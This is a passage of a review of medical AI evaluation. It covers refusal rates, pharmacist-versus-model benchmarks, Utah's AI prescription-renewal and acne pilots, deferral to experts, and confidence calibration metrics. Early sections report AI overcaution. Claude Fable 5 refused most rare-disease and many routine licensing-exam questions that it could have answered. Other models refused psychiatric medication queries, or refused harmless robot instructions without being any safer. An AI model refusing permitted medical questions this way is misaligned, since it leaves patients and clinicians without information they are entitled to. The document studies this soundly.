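Most models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, which makes the case for directness harder to make. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, counted a refusal only when the model declined and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's rate was highest in Zulu, at 2%, and Swahili, at 1.5%, so its refusals mainly affected people who may have fewer other sources in their own language. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 medical answers, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous, and supporters of caution could fairly cite that result for their own side.

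*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Eighteen of the models refused none, but Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%). Its refusals were concentrated on questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, where a usable answer matters a good deal. The number is small, but it is evidence that over-caution can affect drug questions in particular.

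A much larger effect appeared in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave it eight medical tests in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on the US medical licensing examination, and 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. It got 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered right. Of the 258 questions that it refused or got wrong, the three other models in the study all answered 215 correctly. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain the refusals, so they weren't a useful form of abstention.

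The most likely cause of Fable 5's refusals is a filter against biological weapons, though Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm this from outside. By their account of Anthropic's documentation, the filter targets dangerous biology and chemistry, affects fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and leaves the questions it catches to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such a fallback would be a sensible way to limit the harm from needless refusals, but none of the 1,945 refusals in this study, which used Anthropic's API, showed any sign of it. The refused questions included routine anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, and more neutral wording got the model to answer only 9.3% of the refused RareBench cases.

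More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that directed a robotic health attendant. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and the models that refused more of these were no less likely to carry out harmful ones (the rank correlation was −0.099, indistinguishable from zero). Directing a robot differs from answering questions about medicines, but the result suggests that tuning a model to be careful may make it refuse more valid requests without making it any better at spotting dangerous ones.

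Over-caution includes needless warnings as well as refusals, but the warnings are harder to detect. An answer that gives the right dose after three paragraphs of general warnings would not count as a refusal in *HealMed*, yet a patient might give up before reaching the dose. The harm from needless warnings is therefore much less well measured than the harm from refusals.

### Prescription review

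Supporters of direct answers also argue that a model that knows as much as a pharmacist has little reason to defer to one. Prescription review, in which a pharmacist checks a prescription for errors before dispensing it, is a fair way to test whether a model knows that much. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) wrote a prescription review test called RxBench and gave 100 of its questions to 18 models and to 27 pharmacists at three Chinese hospitals. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books.

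The best models scored higher than the pharmacists on all three types of question. On the 51 questions with one correct option, Grok 4 scored 94.1% and the most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2%, a difference of two questions. On the ten questions with several correct options, the best model got eight entirely right and the pharmacists averaged about two. That gap is so large partly because an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no others. On a measure that gives partial credit, the pharmacists scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the best models scored above 0.94.

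The remaining 39 questions are the closest to a pharmacist's work. Each describes a patient and a prescription, and the respondent must identify what is wrong and what to do about it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.431 out of 1, compared with 0.322 for the most senior pharmacists and 0.245 for the most junior. So models can beat pharmacists at this task and still do it badly, at least under a scheme that gives no marks when an answer misidentifies the type of error.

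The test conditions favoured the models. The questions came from training textbooks, which the models may have seen in some form, and a pharmacist at work would look up a drug instead of relying on memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced pharmacists may also lose marks by weighing risks more cautiously than a standardised test rewards. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher.

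A more recent study, *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), reports less favorable results. In April, the researchers asked five chatbots to list every problem in 100 prescriptions from a national pharmacy competition in China, which contained 270 known problems. Kimi found 70.37% of them, and ChatGPT, running on the small and fairly old GPT-4o mini, found 45.19%. No pharmacists took the test, so we can't tell from this study whether a pharmacist would do better or worse than 70%.

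The chatbots did best on errors they could find by checking the prescription against a rule. On average they caught 77.78% of wrong dosage forms and routes of administration, such as a tablet for a patient who needs an injection, but only 41.46% of mismatches between drug and diagnosis and about half of the problems in prescriptions for children and cancer patients. Individual systems were uneven. Qwen found the most drug interactions (72.73%) but the fewest mismatches between drug and diagnosis (17.07%). A pharmacist who had seen it handle interactions well might understandably make the mistake of trusting it on other kinds of error.

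Huang and colleagues recorded false alarms but left them out of the main result, so a chatbot could have listed every conceivable problem without lowering its score. But a pharmacist who had to read such lists for hundreds of prescriptions a day would soon stop reading them.

Some evidence from outside pharmacy suggests that language models have general clinical ability. In the first version of the NOHARM paper, Wu and colleagues compared models with ten internal medicine physicians on 30 of the cases. The physicians could use reference materials but not AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower than the physicians.

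### Averages and rare dangerous answers

Supporters of caution can accept these scores and still reply that a model with a high average may occasionally give an answer that could kill someone. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported in September that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had answered every MedQA question correctly. A model with a perfect exam score could still give a worrying number of dangerous answers.

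If a fraction *p* of a model's answers is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 3% and *n* at 100, that chance is about 5%, so 100 questions without a dangerous answer can't confidently exclude a rate just under 3%. The MedQA test that Okonkwo and colleagues used has 1,273 questions, and even a model that gave no dangerous answers on it could have a rate of about 1 in 425. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. OpenEvidence says 400,000 physicians use its service daily. If each asked one question, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 400 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that doctors' questions resemble those in the exam, and most don't.

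Marking schemes can also hide dangerous answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) had six clinical pharmacists mark eight systems on 48 questions. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 9.3 and 9.5 out of 10 on every type of task, and most of the others averaged above 8. Yet the paper reports that 75% of the systems omitted critical contraindications, for example that a patient with optic nerve inflammation should not take the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. The scheme deducts two points for an incomplete answer, so an otherwise perfect answer might still score 8 even if it left out a warning that could save the patient's sight.

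Language models look less safe when tested on real questions than on examinations. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. The first version of the NOHARM paper compared models' NOHARM scores with their scores on other tests, and none of the other tests, including MedQA, predicted how complete a model's advice would be. Omissions cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so a developer can't infer from a good examination score that a model is safe to answer without warnings.

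### Facts that test questions supply

Examination questions also come with the facts needed to answer them. Huang and colleagues gave each chatbot the patient's sex, age and diagnosis, along with notes such as weight and allergies. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM from real consultations, but they too added details where a case had too little information to judge, and they acknowledge that this may have improved the scores of both models and physicians. A patient who types "how much methotrexate for arthritis?" supplies little of this, so the model has to ask for the missing facts or guess them.

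Supporters of direct answers can reasonably reply that the answer should include the missing facts as conditions, as the best of the three methotrexate answers does with pregnancy. Most supporters of caution would also be satisfied with such an answer, so the two sides nearly agree on questions like this one.

The response works only if the model can identify which facts it needs to request, and these systems seem to have difficulty detecting missing information. In Huang and colleagues' study, the chatbots did worst on prescriptions that lacked a record of a required allergy test. There were only two such problems among the 270, so the result is unreliable, but four of the five chatbots missed both and the fifth, Kimi, found one.

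## The case for expert review as the main safeguard

A pharmacist with those two prescriptions and the patients' records would probably have noticed that the allergy test was missing. People who favour expert review want a pharmacist or doctor to check a model's work to catch this kind of error.

The strongest argument for expert review is that a model produces its answer and its estimate of its own reliability from the same weights, so a gap in what it has learned can make both wrong. If Grossman's team had asked ChatGPT how confident it was that Paxlovid doesn't interact with verapamil, it might well have repeated the mistake and reported high confidence. A pharmacist would look up the pair in an interaction database, whose entries don't depend on what ChatGPT has learned.

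The pharmacist can open the patient's record, find the latest kidney test and phone the prescriber if the dose looks wrong. A pharmacist who lets a lethal dose through may have to answer for it to a licensing board, which is a personal reason to check carefully.

Suppose again that a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. If it attaches a warning to 40 of them, the readers of those 40 must still find out what is wrong. If a pharmacist catches the same 40, those readers get corrected answers. This works only if the pharmacist checks the answers against a source other than the model, because a pharmacist who reads only for plausibility will tend to miss fluently written errors.

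Experts make mistakes too, as the Swiss survey of methotrexate errors shows. The case for expert review is that a second check still helps when the checker's mistakes are different from the model's.

### Training examples, test answers and answers in use

Experts can check a model's work before anyone uses it or while people are using it, and they catch different things at each point.

A pharmacist who reviews training examples might find one that gives methotrexate for arthritis "daily" and correct it to "weekly" before the developer trains the model on it. Clinicians audit training data in the hope that one such correction will improve many later answers without further work. But the pharmacist sees only the example, and the model may still answer "daily" when a patient words the question differently.

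Reviewing test answers shows how often a finished model is wrong. The Christchurch pharmacists did this with Copilot and Gemini, and the physicians behind NOHARM supplied the ratings for a much larger test. A hospital can use such results to decide whether to buy a system or bar it from certain questions, but they don't protect the patient who gets a wrong answer.

Only someone who reviews answers while the model is in use sees the patient's actual question and can stop a particular mistake. But each question adds to the cost of review, so services look for ways to review fewer answers or review them later.

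Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and ten of them are dangerous. A physician who must approve each prescription before its release could stop all ten. A physician who reviews the prescriptions at the end of each week could still find all ten, but some patients will already have taken the drug for several days. That delay may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for methotrexate, where a few daily doses can do harm.

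With a random sample of 10%, the physician would on average see one of the ten dangerous prescriptions, and would have a 35% chance of seeing none (0.9¹⁰). With a 5% sample, that chance rises to 60%. Sampling can therefore show whether a service is getting worse over time, but it does little for patients outside the sample.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is using real prescriptions to try approval first, then later checks, then sampling. The legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of doing so is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

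The first medical pilot, run by the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026 and renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes methotrexate but includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and mistakes with those can also be serious.

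A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a US network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer dose or schedule. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any stage.

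Under the original contract, a physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first step stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move on, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets no longer counts towards antidepressants. The office must also approve the move, and it has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

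After 250 renewals without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for examination scores. The second phase matters because, if physicians also found no dangerous error among the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician thought it was.

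The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, describes the over-caution as good and reports that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other.

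These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, only disagreements went to a second physician. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an approval, but it could not catch anything the first physician had missed in the 91% of cases where they agreed with the system.

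The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. This removes much of what an expert is supposed to add, because a physician who sees only the patient's answers can't notice a kidney test the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list better record requirements among the pilot's improvements.

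After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, but an outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, partly because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

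### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused a day later, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

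That answer is good for the first phase but poor for the later ones, when the software issues renewals before any physician has seen them. The state's better argument is that a medicine must show consistent safety in the first phase before it can move to the later ones. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Other doctors disagree about how risky the pilot is. Managed Healthcare Executive quotes Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen calling it "a dangerous first step", while N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, sees no major concern. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the early physician review and automatic escalation as meaningful safeguards.

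Professional responsibility, one of the main arguments for expert review, also becomes less clear when the software acts first. Every renewal has a licensed physician's name on it. But under the contract, if a Doctronic physician had no direct contact with the patient, the state's licensing division will not discipline them merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the software authorised. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled whether the company carries the responsibility a signing doctor would.

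### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a second kind of pilot, in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Issuing a first prescription is harder than renewing one, because no clinician has already decided that the patient should have the drug. Patients, who must be at least 18, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

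According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or escalate patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have known contraindications.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician checks every case afterwards, in reviews held at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving an escalation or a side effect. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling can't begin before late December.

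To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Whether it reaches 95% could depend on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's renewals would have missed that target if only the first physician's judgement counted (91%), but met it if agreement with either physician was enough (97%). Nolla must at first have two physicians decide every case independently, which avoids some of this ambiguity, provided that the state sets out in advance what happens when they disagree.

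The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to report any severe adverse event or critical system failure in its pilot within 24 hours and go back to full physician review. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Without that testing, a hundred patients would be a weak basis for reducing oversight. The state accepts small numbers here because the creams are unlikely to do lasting harm. It says it becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo, which is similar to the reasoning behind the penalty *c*.

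### Sending only the doubtful cases to an expert

Sampling picks cases at random, so the expert spends most of their time on answers that were fine. Selective deferral tries to send the expert the cases most likely to be wrong and lets the rest through without review. Doctronic's software already does this with fixed rules, for example by referring a case when a patient's information conflicts with the prescription record. A more general approach uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to choose which cases to refer.

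Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested their system, MANANA, on the records of two groups of children with epilepsy in Uganda, of 332 and 367. MANANA reads the notes from a clinic visit and predicts which combination of ten anti-seizure drugs the doctor prescribed. Neurologists found that an ordinary model's mistakes came largely from Western prescribing habits that don't fit Ugandan clinics.

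The researchers corrected this by changing the model's instructions without changing its weights, using 50 patients from the first group. One copy of the model proposed three drug combinations for each visit, another compared them with the doctor's choice and wrote down a possible lesson, and a third turned lessons that recurred across visits into instructions. After 15 rounds, the researchers had several versions of the instructions from different stages of learning.

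Agreement among these versions is the signal for deferral. The researchers kept the five that did best on another 20 patients and had each propose three combinations for every new case. A version's first choice scores 0.85, its second 0.11 and its third 0.04. The system averages these scores over the five versions, giving more weight to those that did better. With equal weights, a drug that four versions put first and one puts second scores 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. A drug that two versions put first and the others leave out scores 0.34. The lower the top score, the stronger the case for sending the child's notes to a specialist.

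| Cases the system keeps | Agreement with the doctor, first group | Agreement with the doctor, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The signal clearly separates easy cases from hard ones. In the first group, agreement was 70% overall and 90% in the confident half, which implies about 50% in the half that would go to a specialist. The specialist would therefore spend time on cases where the system's first choice is wrong about half the time. Impressively, the signal also worked in the second group, whose records the system had not learned from.

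The confident half still contains errors, though. At 90% agreement, a clinic with 1,000 visits would let through 500 predictions, 50 of which would differ from what the doctor would have prescribed. Some of those may be reasonable alternatives, since the doctor's choice isn't always the best and can depend on which drugs are in stock. But the study scored only drug names, so it provides no evidence about dosing errors. A prediction with the right drug at ten times the right dose would have counted as correct.

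Rajesh and colleagues also chose the cut-offs after the fact, to show the trade-off. A clinic would have to set one in advance and keep checking it as its patients changed. The researchers don't consider the system ready to prescribe alone, and they want a clinician to oversee every recommendation in any real use.

Selective deferral can also miss errors because the five versions all run on one model. If that model has learned something false about a drug, all five may agree on the mistake, and the case won't go to an expert. A model's stated confidence has the same weakness. A service can limit the damage by also sending experts a random sample of the confident cases, which lets it estimate how many of those are wrong.

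### What the rules ask of reviewers

US federal law addresses expert review mainly through requirements on the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this condition. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt, because no professional reviews its recommendations before they reach the patient.

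A reviewable answer to a drug question would include the relevant passage of the label and the facts about the patient that the model used. But a busy doctor may never open the cited sources, so the answer may still go unreviewed.

Utah's agreements go further for the companies they cover by specifying who reviews which prescriptions and when. They relax only state rules, and the state says they leave the FDA's authority over medical software intact. Guidance from pharmacy bodies tends to be more general. When the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists announced the Long Island results in 2023, it urged pharmacists to evaluate whether particular AI tools are suitable for questions about medicines, and to keep teaching patients which sources to trust. Pharmacists who follow this advice would judge the tool as well as its individual answers, but the advice doesn't specify how many answers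 to check.

### Cost, delay and approval by habit

Full review is affordable only for a narrow service. If each of OpenEvidence's 400,000 daily physician users asked one question, and a pharmacist took five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take about 33,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 4,000 pharmacists. Checking a 10% sample would still take more than 400 pharmacists. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore, and that fee would pay for little of a physician's time.

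Review also removes some of the appeal of these systems. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. If a physician must approve every renewal, patients have to wait for the physician again. Supporters of direct answers would add that nobody counts the patients who give up during the wait, while a wrong prescription is eventually reported.

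Approval by habit is the more serious objection because it affects whether review works at all. A reviewer who sees a tidy history and a recommendation can approve it with one click, and will usually be right to. The problem gets worse as the software improves. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a physician who reviews 50 a day will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days, after approving nearly a thousand safe ones.

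High agreement between physicians and software, such as Doctronic's 91%, could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers aren't looking closely. Adding a second reviewer doesn't show which, since two people who approve by habit will also agree with each other. Having physicians record their own decision before seeing the software's would help. A service could also add a few prescriptions with known errors to each week's reviews and count how many the reviewers stop.

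## How confidence, abstention and humility are measured

Researchers can test a model's caution much as a service tests its reviewers with known errors. They ask the model questions with known answers and count how many of its wrong answers include a hedge, meaning either a referral or an expression of doubt about that answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 drug questions and gets 20 wrong. It hedges on 30 answers, of which 12 are wrong. *Hedge recall* is the share of wrong answers on which the model hedges, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Hedge precision* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Of the 70 answers without a hedge, 8 are wrong, so a reader who relies only on those faces an error rate of 11.4% instead of 20%.

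A model can raise its recall just by hedging more often. If 20 of its 100 answers are wrong, hedging on all 100 flags every error, but its precision is 20%, the same as its error rate, so the user can't tell from the hedges which answers to check. Hedging on 30 answers at random also gives a precision of about 20% and flags about 6 of the errors.

Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one figure, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The first model's F1 is 0.48, and that of the model that always hedges is 0.33. But F1 gives equal weight to a missed error and a needless hedge, and with methotrexate a missed error is clearly worse.

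For abstention, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of figures, measuring how often the model abstains on questions that call for abstention and how often it abstains on answerable ones. The researchers decide in advance which questions call for abstention, whereas the hedge counts depend on which answers turn out wrong, so the two approaches can give different results. If a patient with failing kidneys asks for an exact methotrexate dose and gives no test results, the model should abstain even if its guess would have been right.

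### Results by risk

Overall figures can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, 25 of them high-risk, and each gets 8 high-risk and 12 low-risk questions wrong.

| | Hedges on high-risk answers | High-risk errors caught | Hedges on low-risk answers | Low-risk errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 8 of 8 | 18 | 4 of 12 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 of 8 | 30 | 12 of 12 |

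Each model hedges on 30 answers, including 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so both have 60% recall and 40% precision, and 11.4% of their unhedged answers are wrong. But Model A's only unhedged errors are ones like a wrong storage temperature, while Model B never hedges when it gives a wrong dose. Model B gives an unhedged wrong answer to 32% of high-risk questions.

Splitting the results leaves few errors in each group. Although Model A caught all 8 high-risk errors, its true miss rate for such errors could still be as high as about 31%, by the same calculation as for rare dangerous answers. A convincing test therefore needs far more than 25 high-risk questions.

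Some researchers weight the results by severity instead. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a test built on 60 clinical scenarios, multiplies each harm score by a weight, usually 4 for emergencies, 3 for questions about managing medicines and 1 for control cases in which caution is the right answer. Dangerous errors then count for more, but because the total is still one number, many small successes can offset one lethal failure.

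### Where a confidence figure comes from

To hedge selectively, a system needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. The most direct estimate is the token probability. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret for ordinary answers. "Once a week", "weekly" and "every seven days" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability among them, so a low figure may reflect doubt about the phrasing rather than the schedule. Developers also don't always make the probabilities available, which is why Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison in *Knowing When to Abstain*. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), token probabilities also become less reliable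 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot, and the user can read the result. But models tend to give nearly the same high figure every time. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the nine models stated their confidence in multiples of five, with little variation. Median confidence ranged from 90 for one version of Llama to 100 for GPT-3.5, which answered about 60% of the questions correctly.

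A third method is to ask the same question many times. If a model answers "weekly" seven times out of ten and "daily" three times, its confidence in "weekly" is 70%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence, though it takes more computing. Changing the prompt didn't consistently improve calibration. Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, and the Ugandan epilepsy system has this weakness.

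Finally, researchers can judge a model's confidence from its wording, the only sign of confidence most patients see. But someone has to turn the words into a score, and one reader may take "rarely" to mean 1% and another 10%.

Whichever method they use, researchers usually measure a model's confidence only after giving it all the facts. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that existing medical tests therefore overlook how confidence changes as more facts arrive. This is a serious gap for drug questions, because a model should be less confident in a dose before it has the kidney results than after.

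### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ right, then

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|.

Suppose the model with 20 errors states 95% confidence on its 70 unhedged answers and 60% on its 30 hedged ones. It gets 62 of the 70 right (88.6%) and 18 of the 30 (60%). Its ECE is 0.7 × |0.886 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0.60 − 0.60|, or about 0.045, which means its stated confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

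A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that states 80% on all 100 answers and gets 80 right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a pharmacist decide which answers to check. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others in the same group. If a model states 80% on 40 dose questions and 40 storage questions, and gets 24 dose questions and all 40 storage questions right, its ECE is again zero, although it is overconfident about doses by 20 percentage points.

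The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 80% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the model with two confidence levels scores 0.69.

GPT-4o's results show why both calibration error and AUROC matter. In the token probability study, its calibration error was below 10 percentage points for both stated confidence and token probability, which is easy to achieve for a model that is right 89% of the time and nearly always expresses high confidence. But its AUROC was about 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability.

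The *Brier score* combines calibration with accuracy. It averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong dose stated with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, and the same dose at 60% adds 0.36. GPT-4o's Brier scores were 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probabilities, so the difference between the two barely showed on this measure.

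### Error against the share of questions answered

A hospital that wants to pass doubtful questions to a pharmacist needs to know how many errors would remain at each threshold. For a confidence threshold *t*, let *n*(*t*) be the number of answers at or above it and *w*(*t*) the number of those that are wrong. Then

coverage(*t*) = *n*(*t*)/*N* and error(*t*) = *w*(*t*)/*n*(*t*).

Plotting error against coverage at every confidence threshold gives the *error-coverage curve*, a modern version of Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections. The model in the example has an error rate of 20% when it answers all 100 questions and 11.4% when it answers only the 70 it is most confident about. If its confidence were uninformative, the error rate would stay at about 20% no matter how many questions it declined to answer.

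GPT-4o's figures give a real point on such a curve. At the study's best threshold for token probability, GPT-4o would have kept 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. That implies coverage of about 72% and an error rate of 2% among those answers, down from 11%. The best threshold for stated confidence implies coverage of about 62% and an error rate of 5%, so token probability allows more answers with fewer errors. The researchers chose both thresholds using the same questions they tested them on, so a hospital would probably see somewhat worse results on new questions.

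The curve doesn't account for the downsides of a referral, so a model can look very safe at 30% coverage even if many patients never reach a pharmacist.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, built so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It starts from questions with known answers, called the calibration set. In one common version, which Machcha and colleagues use, each option *y* for a question *x* gets the score

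*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the probability the model gives that option. The researcher computes this score for the right answer to each calibration question and finds a cut-off *q* that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new question, the prediction set is

*C*(*x*) = all options *y* with *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*.

Suppose a pharmacist calibrates on 99 dosing questions and takes the 90th smallest score, which is 0.80. The set then includes every option the model gives a probability of at least 20%. When asked how often a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate, the model gives "weekly" 70%, "daily" 22%, "twice a week" 5% and "monthly" 3%, so the set is {weekly, daily}. Because the set has two members, the system passes the question to the pharmacist, who can see which answers to check. If the model had given "weekly" 97%, the set would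 have had one member and the system could have answered.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but only on average across questions. The 10% of sets that miss the right answer could include the sets for most of the methotrexate questions, and a set that wrongly contained only "daily" would look like a confident answer. Calibrating separately on high-risk questions helps if there are enough of them.

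The guarantee also requires the calibration questions to be exchangeable with the new ones (*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, 2023). Roughly, both sets must come from the same mix of questions. If a hospital calibrates on licensing exam questions and then lets patients type their own, the guarantee no longer holds.

For free-text answers, which have no fixed list of options, *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) divides each answer into claims and removes the doubtful ones. Its test data include 627 questions about medicines. But GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled which claims were true, so the method's guarantee is only as good as those labels. Removing a claim can also be harmful if it was the warning not to take methotrexate every day.

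### Rubrics for open answers

For free text, researchers more often use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

In *JHealthBench-L*, an adaptation of part of HealthBench for Japan (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), each conversation has its own criteria, with positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest possible positive total.

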